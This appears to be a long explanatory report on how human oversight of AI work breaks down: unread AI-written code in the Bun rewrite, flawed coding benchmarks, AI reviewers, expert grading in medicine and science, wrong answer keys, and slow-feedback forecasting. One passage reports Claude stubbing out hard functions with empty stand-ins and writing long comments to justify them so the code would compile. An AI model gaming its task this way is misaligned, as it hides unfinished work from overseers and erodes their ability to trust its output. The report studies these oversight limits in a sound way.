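The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the merged change added 1,009,272 lines. How long would one full reading take? If a careful reviewer gets through 200 to 400 lines an hour, which is an assumption and would vary with the code, the answer is:

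- for the original's 535,496 lines, about 1,340 to 2,680 hours
- for the 1,009,272 lines that Sumner merged, about 2,520 to 5,050 hours

At 40 hours a week, one person would need 63 to 126 weeks to read the merged change. To finish within the 11 days, that person would have had to read more than one line a second, day and night. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and one minute's output would have taken a person 3 to 6.5 hours to review.

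Sumner relied on several other checks instead:

- **Existing tests.** Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million separate checks on Linux. They didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so they worked on the new version too. Sumner says he skipped and deleted none, and he checked by hand that they were really running.
- **AI reviewers.** Two further copies of Claude examined each piece of code before it joined the rest. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to assume that it was wrong and find out why.
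- **Partial reading.** Sumner checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences, and compared a lot of the Rust code with the original side by side.
- **Gradual release.** Merging the code didn't send it to every user. Volunteers could install a test version, and Anthropic used the new Bun in one of its own products before the official release.

The new version had 19 known regressions, faults that the old version didn't have, and the team has fixed them all. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. In Zig, the check on that line runs in every copy of the program. In Rust, it runs during testing but is left out of the copy that users get. In one place the check also did work the program needed, so users' copies skipped that work while everything looked fine to developers.

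Nineteen known faults is very few for a million lines, and Sumner counts 128 older bugs that the new version fixes. But he works for the company that sells Claude, and the nineteen don't include faults that nobody has found yet. The job was also unusually easy to check, because the old program showed what the new one should do in almost every situation and its developers had spent years writing tests for it. A team that asks AI for a million lines of new software has no old version to compare it with.

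### How far to trust a passed test

When people use code they haven't read, they rely heavily on tests. The best evidence about the quality of tests comes from benchmarks that grade AI systems on programming. Each task in SWE-bench is a real fault reported in one of 12 open-source projects, which the AI system has to fix without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others should pass both before and after, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

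Many of these tests were poor, so in 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI withdrew its support for this benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had re-examined each of 138 tasks that one of its models kept failing, and at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The share among the other 362 could be quite different, since OpenAI picked the 138 because a model had failed them.

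OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions omit or contradict. Others check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

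Tests that check too little are the most dangerous kind for oversight, because they let bad code go into use without attracting attention. A test that rejects good code wastes time, but someone will probably notice it.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how often code that passes tests is good enough to use. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR staff reviewed AI agents' work on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents' code often worked as intended, but it needed more work before it could be used because of missing tests, poor formatting or other weaknesses.

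METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used better judges. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from five models and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%.

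After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from untidy code to fixes that broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than when automatic tests did.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems because they had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. The models are also old by now, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. Still, maintainers noticed problems that the tests had missed. They also rejected nearly a third of the human fixes that their own projects had once accepted, which shows how inconsistent expert reviewers are.

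### AI systems as reviewers

In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in ChatGPT's code, and found that it also reported bugs that didn't exist. AI review has since become routine in some places (see the 84% in the table above), but He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate it.

AI reviewers can find faults that are hard for people to see. In one of Sumner's examples, the new code called another part of the system to close a connection, then immediately freed the memory the connection was using. The other part closes the connection a moment later, so it would have used the freed memory and then tried to free it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but an AI reviewer that was given only the change found the fault and proposed a short fix.

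OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is a rare case where AI-led and human reviews covered the same material. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher who read the agents' summaries judged 200 to be broken. Groups of five engineers judged 249 to be broken. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-led review did so in 4.1%. Nobody knows which review was right about each task, but the AI-led review may be weakest at noticing what a test leaves out. Neither review examined the tasks that the filter had passed.

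An AI reviewer's false alarms add to what people have to read. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 changes, 50 contain a serious fault, and the AI reviewer flags 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 40 faulty changes and 95 sound ones. People then have 135 changes to read instead of 1,000, but about 70% of those are sound, and after a while people may stop taking the warnings seriously. The other 10 faulty changes are among the 865 that nobody reads.

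Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, together they miss 4% when their misses are unrelated, but still 20% when they always miss the same ones. Bun's code and its reviews all came from Claude. Hiding the author's reasoning from the reviewers should make them less likely to accept a bad argument, but it can't give them knowledge the model lacks.

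People still have work to do when AI reviewers read most of the code. When Sumner asked Claude to get all the code to compile, it replaced some of the difficult functions with empty stand-ins that compiled, and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner noticed the pattern while watching the output and told the AI reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to defend it. The problem stopped within a few hours. He could correct thousands of lines by changing one instruction, but only because he understood what the code was for and saw that something was wrong.

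He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review, set targets for how much code people read and how carefully, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more. Companies would then at least be choosing where to give up human review. Management at the company they studied watched the number of merged pull requests, which showed the faster output but not the decline in review.

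### Has oversight of software already failed?

Measured by how much AI-written code people read, oversight of software seems to fail early, mainly because there is more code than reviewers have time to read. At one company nearly a third of changes had no human review, and Bun's million lines were merged after people had read only part of them. METR's maintainers could still explain what was wrong with the fixes they rejected, and Sumner could understand any part of the new Bun he chose to read. A company could get every line read by hiring more reviewers or accepting less code, but few seem likely to do so while their competitors speed up.

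Some signs suggest that a competence limit could follow. The original fixes behind METR's 2026 study changed about 17 lines on average, and the AI models in it are a year old. None of these studies tested whether experts can judge how a 50,000-line change affects the rest of a large program, which is a different task. People who review less code may also come to know less about the systems they are responsible for.

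Unread code can still be fairly safe to use when its faults show quickly. A team can release a new version to 1% of its users, watch for crashes and complaints, and then either extend the release in stages or go back to the old version. Feedback takes hours or days instead of years, and most mistakes affect few people. This is probably a large part of why less thorough review hasn't yet led to an obvious rise in failures.

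The method doesn't work for faults that cause no trouble at first. A security hole has no visible effect until somebody uses it, and going back to an earlier version of the software doesn't recover stolen data. Bun's developers ran 11 rounds of AI security review after the merge, and they feed unusual inputs to parts of the program around the clock to see what breaks. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the AI reviewers or the unusual inputs finding the right weakness before an attacker does.

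Poor design also takes a long time to show. Developers call it technical debt when code works today but makes every later change slower and riskier. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research in which projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor sped up briefly but accumulated more of this debt. By contrast, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble building on code written with AI help than on other code. Their own data can't settle the question because the share of AI-authored changes at the company rose fastest after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, which leaves only a few months for design problems to appear.

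## Medicine and specialised science: too few people able to grade

In most of medicine and science, someone with the right training has to read and judge an AI system's answer, because no program can confirm that a diagnosis is right or that a biological finding is new. Such people are few, busy and expensive. Software and mathematics depend less on expert readers, since a team can run code that nobody has read and Lean can check a proof that nobody can follow.

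### Questions that a web search can't settle

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a test built around this shortage. It contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, collected from people who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject. Other specialists in the same subject answered them, as did highly skilled people from other fields, who could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on each question. The specialists chose the listed answer 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%, when guessing would give 25%. Extra time and web access helped people without the training very little, which makes this a competence limit.

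Rein and colleagues wanted a gap between the two groups so that researchers could run sandwiching experiments like the one Bowman and colleagues ran in 2022. When the questions were released, GPT-4 scored only 39%. Since late 2025 the strongest models have scored above 90% on the "diamond" questions, a subset of 198 chosen partly because specialists agreed on the answers, and AI now outscores humans at every level of expertise on science tests of this kind. Researchers can still run the experiment because the questions have an answer key, but current models make few mistakes for participants to catch.

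The specialists' score was low partly because of slips, and it rises to 74% if we discount the clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. On the remaining quarter of the questions, either the specialist lacked the knowledge or the answer key was doubtful, and a third specialist would have to determine which.

### Doctors grading medical answers

Health advice rarely has a single right answer, so doctors grade it against checklists. OpenAI released the largest set of these, HealthBench, in May 2025. According to TechRound's *What is OpenAI HealthBench*, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on its 5,000 realistic conversations, each of which ends with a question for the model. The checklists contain 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or a penalty for misleading the user. A checklist for a message about chest pain might add points for telling the person to call an ambulance and subtract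 them for advising the person to wait until morning. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 grades the answers against the checklists.

OpenAI also had doctors write answers to the same questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors working alone scored lowest. Doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models, but by April 2025 they could no longer improve those from the newest models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

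Those doctors had stopped adding anything the checklists rewarded, but that doesn't mean they couldn't grade. Doctors had written the checklists, and people can often spot what is missing from an answer they couldn't have written. The comparison may also be a little unfair, since doctors used to short conversations with patients may leave out points that a chatbot routinely includes.

More recent scores support this. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison on about 150 primary-care cases. On the study's exploratory 100-point scale, Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 for its choice of tests and examinations, while physicians scored 66.9. For initial treatment, Opus scored 86.6 and physicians scored 61.2. If such results hold up, a typical family doctor who grades the best models will usually be grading work better than their own.

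Doctors also disagree about the grades. In OpenAI's own check, pairs of doctors agreed 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of criterion, and GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines why doctors disagree, using 60,896 judgements by 186 of them on whether an answer meets a criterion. Most answer–criterion pairs had two judges, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

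That agreement is fairly high partly because doctors said yes 77% of the time. Two people saying yes at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of pairs (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). So the doctors were responding to what they read, though less consistently than the raw figure suggests.

Replacing unusually strict or lenient doctors would hardly reduce disagreement, because differences between individual doctors explain only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Most of the variation, 81.8%, depends on the particular case in ways that Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't predict from its specialty, wording or length. They found that missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds that doctors disagreed, while real uncertainty in medical knowledge made no difference. Better-written test cases could therefore remove some of the disagreement, but probably not much, because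 these flaws explain only about 3% of it.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,217 scores that physicians in seven published studies had given to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Physicians gave matching scores 95% of the time on one set of treatment decisions but only 67% of the time on a set of difficult diagnoses. The diagnoses used a 19-point scale, which makes exact matches harder, and some of the AI answers came from older models such as GPT-4. Only 11 physicians produced all the scores, so much of what researchers know about AI's clinical reasoning rests on the individual judgment of a very small group.

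### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key saves expert time because specialists settle each answer once and a computer does the marking after that. But the key has to be right, and the people who write keys for very hard questions make many mistakes.

Humanity's Last Exam, published in 2025, is a test of 2,500 questions from many academic fields. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, doubted some of the answers and audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) reports the audit's finding that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 points). Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that the audit covered 321 questions and that the literature supported about half the answers, while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

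One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key listed oganesson. People have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, in laboratories, and it may be neither a gas nor noble. For another question, the key gave one hour as the time limit for using a single-dose ampoule after opening it. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the standard allows an hour for vials, but that staff should use an ampoule immediately.

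The organisers had told reviewers that they needn't fully verify a question's reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes. They also accepted only questions that leading AI models got wrong. This filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, so researchers can trust the resulting test less as AI improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those survive the filter. Nearly all the faulty ones survive too, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. About a fifth of the finished test then has wrong keys, up from a twentieth of the submissions. If models could answer 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of those would survive, and about half the test would have wrong keys.

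Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, ran its own check on the biology, chemistry and health questions and found a high rate of disagreement. Experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all of Humanity's Last Exam, with two independent teams of experts proposing repairs and another group deciding between them. They passed 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143, some of which had correct answers but faulty wording or explanations. They couldn't settle the other 689, more than a quarter, and labelled each with the kind of specialist it still needs. AI models scored 7 to 10 points higher overall on the revised questions, and 30 to 40 points higher where the original question or answer had been wrong. Models helped with the checking, so some of the gain could reflect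 experts moving towards the models' answers.

Mathematics had the same trouble with FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which runs it, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records the results of the human review that followed, published on 12 June. It found errors in 42% of problems, and Epoch AI corrected 135 of these and removed 12. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so it isn't surprising that the original vetting missed so many errors.

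AI helped find these errors and people could confirm them, which is encouraging. But checking for disagreement between the answer key and AI models tends to miss questions where both give the same wrong answer.

### How wrong keys distort high scores

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when the marking is imperfect. Let θ be the true share of a model's answers that are right, s the chance that a right answer is marked right, and α the chance that a wrong answer is marked right. The measured score r is then:

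r = s × θ + α × (1 − θ)

The formula applies to answer keys as well as human markers. If 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong and a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key, then s = 0.9 and α = 0, and the measured score is nine-tenths of the true one.

| True accuracy | Measured score | Answers marked wrong, out of 100 | Of those, answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 46 | 6 (13%) |
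| 90% | 81% | 19 | 9 (47%) |
| 99% | 89.1% | 10.9 | 9.9 (91%) |

Bad answer keys are a minor problem when grading the weakest model, but they account for nine out of ten of the strongest model's apparent mistakes. The strongest model makes a tenth as many errors as the middle one, yet its measured error rate is more than half as high. The ranking stays the same because the bad keys lower every model's score by the same proportion, but the measured error rate would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the best model was safe enough to use.

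A model can score above 90% on this test only by repeating some of the errors in the answer key, either because it has memorised the key or because it learned the same misconception as the question writer. A very high score on a test with a known error rate is therefore a warning sign.

If researchers know s and α, they can reverse the formula and recover the true accuracy:

θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

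To estimate s and α, however, they need a sample of answers whose correctness they already know, which requires a better grader than the one they are checking. When s equals α, the method breaks down and oversight fails completely, because right and wrong answers are equally likely to pass and the score contains no information about the model.

### Grading research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried grading whole research papers, which are harder to grade than exam questions with short answers. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted by human researchers to the leading AI conference NeurIPS, and gave each to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and hardware for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

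The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including long literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One author objected that an agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

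The authors were confident in their verdicts and gave specific reasons, so experts could still judge this kind of work in mid-2026. They knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the problem, but Kirgis and colleagues think the faults were too plain for either to matter much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a repeat of one experiment. Kirgis and colleagues haven't yet reported results for newer models such as Opus 5.

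The design is hard to scale. The graders had spent months on the same questions, and each review took days, so the study has only two papers. Ordinary peer review takes less work but is much less reliable. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

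The agents' own AI reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, though it buried the serious ones among minor complaints. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the stricter tool would accept good work or reject everything. In the formula's terms, its α was low, but nobody measured its s.

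In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) used 72 statistics projects from a graduate course at the University of Michigan. About five fellow students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked it. In April and May 2026, the researchers had four versions of an AI reviewer, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, review the same projects.

On average, each AI version found only 32% to 36% of the weaknesses that the students had found and the instructor had confirmed. The students were better at judging whether a conclusion followed from the evidence, whether a result had been misinterpreted and whether the model suited the question. The AI reviewers found faults that required reading the code. In one epidemic project, the text tied the number of people losing immunity to the number who had recovered, but the code tied it to the number currently infected.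 All four AI versions noticed the mismatch, and no student did. One AI version also proposed an incorrect fix for a related fault.

Students are not professional referees. Lee and colleagues used AI to match the two sets of comments, and when they checked the matches, 75% were clearly correct and 7% were incorrect. They confirmed by hand only some of the findings that only the AI reported. Even so, the results suggest that human reviewers were passing work with serious hidden errors before AI wrote any of it, and that experts who grade with AI help will catch more than experts or AI would alone.

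### Who can judge a new enzyme?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of a new enzyme system in viruses. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase, an arrangement that resembles the system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

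Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group hadn't published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worries that Anthropic used those findings to train later models. Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knows of no earlier publication on the system.

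Several different judgements are tangled together here, and they need different people:

- **Is the pattern real?** Many computational biologists could check this against the DNA databases.
- **What does the system do?** Anthropic hasn't established this, and outside scientists call the finding interesting but preliminary. Laboratory experiments can find out.
- **Was it already known?** A search of published work would have missed the Copenhagen results. The people best able to recognise the finding were a group with its own claim to it.
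- **Did Claude work it out unaided?** Only Anthropic has the training records, so outside biologists can't answer this however much they know.

Small specialties have few neutral experts, because almost everyone qualified to judge a result is a rival, a collaborator or a former student of someone involved.

### What 5,000 expert judgements cost

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations. Suppose a developer has a set of answers that size and wants three specialists to grade each one, so that two can outvote one. That requires 15,000 judgements. The table assumes a fee of $200 an hour and compares short answers, which take 15 minutes to grade, with research-level answers, which take an eight-hour day.

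| | 15 minutes per judgement | One day per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Total expert time | 3,750 hours | 120,000 hours |
| Cost at $200 an hour | $750,000 | $24 million |
| Time from each of 1,000 specialists | 3.75 hours | 120 hours |
| Time from each of 50 specialists | 75 hours | 2,400 hours |

A large AI company can easily afford the grading in the left-hand column, and in a field with thousands of qualified people it could probably finish within weeks. Money helps much less in a field with only fifty qualified people. Each of them would have to spend nearly two full working weeks grading short answers, or 60 weeks grading research-level ones. If everyone gave four hours a month, the short answers would take about 19 months, and the developer would have replaced the model by then. If only ten of the fifty helped at that rate, the short answers would take almost eight years.

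Sampling makes this far more manageable. To estimate how often a model is right, the developer could have the specialists grade a random 400 answers instead of all 5,000. If about 90% were good, the estimate would be accurate to within roughly 3 points, and each of the fifty specialists would spend only six hours grading. This works for testing a model but not for approval, where the aim is to stop each bad answer from reaching a patient, because the other 4,600 answers go unread.

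Three graders also protect against error less than they seem to in a small field. Like AI reviewers built on the same model, specialists who trained in the same few laboratories may make the same mistakes, in which case the second and third opinions add little.

### Stretching expert time with checklists and AI graders

Once doctors have written a checklist, an AI grader can apply it to any number of answers, so nobody has to pay specialists again for every new model. The later HealthBench Professional follows this approach with 525 conversations between clinicians and AI models, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). That paper adjusts the scores for length because long answers can sway automatic graders. It also uses PhysicianBench, in which AI agents work with patient records. Part of the marking there needs no judgement, since a program can check whether the agent left the record in the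 right state.

Buckley and colleagues tested how well AI models can replace physicians as graders. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the published scoring instructions and compared the models' scores with the physicians'.

| Cases | Agreement between physicians | Agreement of the best AI grader with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude) |
| Published hospital cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
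| Real emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Write-ups of clinical reasoning | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Difficult diagnoses, 19-point scale | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |

The best AI grader did about as well as a physician on three of the five sets, but no single model matched the physicians on all five. On the difficult diagnoses, Gemini matched the physicians, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed with them only 28% and 30% of the time. A hospital would have needed physicians' scores to know which model to use.

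Buckley and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, PrecepTron, on a few dozen physician-graded cases or fewer for each task. For the difficult diagnoses, training on 93 graded answers to two cases raised its agreement from 46% to 61%. It reproduced the main findings of five published studies without any new human grading. This saves a lot of expert time, and the model is small enough for a hospital to run without sending patient data elsewhere.

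An AI grader trained this way also learns the physicians' weaknesses. Using PrecepTron, Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-5 got credit for 42% of the published hospital cases after seeing only about the first 40 of roughly 1,080 words. GPT-5 listed ten possible diagnoses, and the lenient version of the scoring gives credit if the right one is anywhere on the list. Its first choice was right in only 12% of cases. Buckley and colleagues suspect that such scoring rewards good guesses as well as sound reasoning. Physicians who grade a few dozen full answers might never notice this leniency, which an AI grader repeats thousands of times.

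Specialists therefore have to keep checking the grader on answers from the newest models. Physicians and an AI grader may agree about GPT-4's obvious mistakes but both miss a later system's subtler ones. Checking the grader takes much less time than grading every answer, so checklists and AI graders can raise a capacity limit by a factor of ten or a hundred. They can't overcome a competence limit, because nobody would know whether the grader was right.

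### Scarce experts and absent ones

Higher fees can ease a shortage of experts by persuading more specialists to grade answers. Universities can also train more specialists, though training a medical specialist often takes more than ten years from the start of medical school. AI tools that find relevant papers or check calculations let each specialist grade more answers. These measures work as long as a qualified person with enough time can still tell good answers from bad.

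Most of the evidence in medicine and science still fits a shortage of people able to grade. Mathematicians confirmed the errors in FrontierMath once somebody had flagged them, and the authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues explained exactly why the AI papers failed. Many of the 689 unsettled questions in Humanity's Last Exam may need only the right specialist. The clearest sign of a problem worse than a shortage is that doctors could no longer improve the best models' answers in 2025. Improving an answer and grading it take different skills, so this only suggests that the difference in ability between doctors and the systems they grade is small for written advice.

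Disagreement among experts alone can't show whether a field lacks the time to grade AI answers or the competence to do it. Experts may disagree because they are rushed, because the case leaves out something important, or because none of them knows the answer. Researchers could test for this by planting answers with known errors among the real ones, then giving the graders more time. If the graders then catch the errors, the field is short of expert time, but if extra time makes no difference, it lacks the competence. The planted errors have to be as subtle as the ones a strong AI system would make, and these get harder to write as the systems improve.

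Unlike exam-style grading, experiments can check an AI system's work when no expert is able to judge it. If an AI system proposed an enzyme that no biologist understood, a laboratory could still test whether it edits genes. Likewise, a clinical trial can show that a drug works before anybody knows why. This approach requires that people agree on what would count as success and are able to wait for the result. Laboratory tests may take weeks, but a treatment meant to prevent heart attacks may need years of follow-up before anyone can tell whether the advice to use it was good.

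## Forecasts, strategy and research: answers that cannot be graded for years

People often have to act on a forecast or a strategy years before anyone can tell whether it was any good. Evaluators may therefore lose the ability to judge AI outputs sooner here than in mathematics, even if AI is less impressive here. If so, the order in which oversight fails depends more on how long feedback takes in each domain than on how capable AI is there.

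### How evaluators learn from results

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist known for showing how often intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition is often right. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions: the work has to contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

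Nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, because they had seen many sick babies and soon found out which ones got worse. Financial analysts and intelligence officers get similar feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They can therefore be just as confident in long-term judgements, even though they have never had a chance to learn how to make them well. They can't detect the problem from how confident they feel, because wrong intuitions feel much the same as right ones.

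Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who predicted which patients on his ward would get typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. An investor who funds only the projects an AI system recommends has a milder form of this problem, because nobody finds out whether the rejected projects would have succeeded.

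How long would it take to find out whether a forecaster's probabilities can be trusted? A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Someone whose "90%" events really happen only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, so ten forecasts aren't enough. After a hundred, about 70 of the events will have happened instead of 90, which is hard to miss. If a forecaster needs n results, makes r forecasts a year and waits d years for each result, the time needed is:

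years until calibration = n/r + d

A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day and sees the result the next day has a hundred results in just over three months. A strategist who makes four major recommendations a year, each of which takes five years to play out, needs 30 years to get as many: 25 to make the recommendations and five more to see how the last ones turn out. An AI system could make all hundred recommendations in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait five years for the results, and a single recession could cause most of the recommendations to fail at once.

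Evaluators' tools have the same problem. Researchers can test an AI grader of medical answers on cases that specialists have already settled. For a grader of thirty-year plans, they could only measure how often it agrees with experts whose judgement nobody has tested. Because results don't arrive for years, evaluators who approve bad plans see nothing go wrong in the meantime.

### A new leading model every seven weeks

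Developers release new models while evaluators wait for results. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median time between changes of leader on Epoch AI's index of general capability was about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 15 times before people could grade a decision that takes two years to evaluate. This is a rough estimate, because a few long gaps would lower the count without affecting the median, and some new leaders are barely better than the old ones.

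| Type of work | Wait for a result | Changes of leading model at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast about events 50 days ahead | 50 days | 1 |
| A four-month forecasting tournament | 17 weeks | 2 or 3 |
| A laboratory trial, from first session to publication | 34 weeks | 5 |
| A business decision with results after two years | 104 weeks | 15 |
| A forecast made in 2026 about 2040 | 14 years | About 100, if the pace lasted |

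Late results are still useful because they show whether the evaluators judged well, and people change more slowly than AI models do. New models may also share the weaknesses of old ones, as KataGo's networks did. But a company that learns a model gave it good advice two years ago still knows little about the model it is using today.

### Forecasts over weeks and months

Short-range forecasting is the easiest of these cases to grade. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and AI systems estimate how likely various future events are. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier competitions, set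 the human standard.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. These questions often require judgement about unusual events. On questions generated from data such as economic statistics and share prices, 17 AI systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

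The comparison has two weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with today's AI systems. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, also points out that forecasters receive the current market price with each market question. Of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by 11 August, none had clearly beaten the price it was given. A system could therefore do well on these questions partly by staying close to that price.

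Competitions give similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest, for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such results to exhibition matches. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a team of professionals outscored a team of the best AI systems in every quarterly comparison from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and in February Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

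People who disagree about these results can later find out who was right. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary list, and some commentators announced that AI had caught up. By mid-April, three of the four had dropped back as more questions were resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the scores supported its account. On market questions, the best AI system had a Brier score of about 0.059, compared with about 0.039 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July, about four months after the first announcements, the claim that AI had caught up had much better support.

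Developers can also test an AI system's forecasts on past events instead of waiting for future ones. They give the system only the information available before the event, ask for a forecast, change the instructions and try again. People can't practise this way on an election whose result they already know.

### Forecasts over decades

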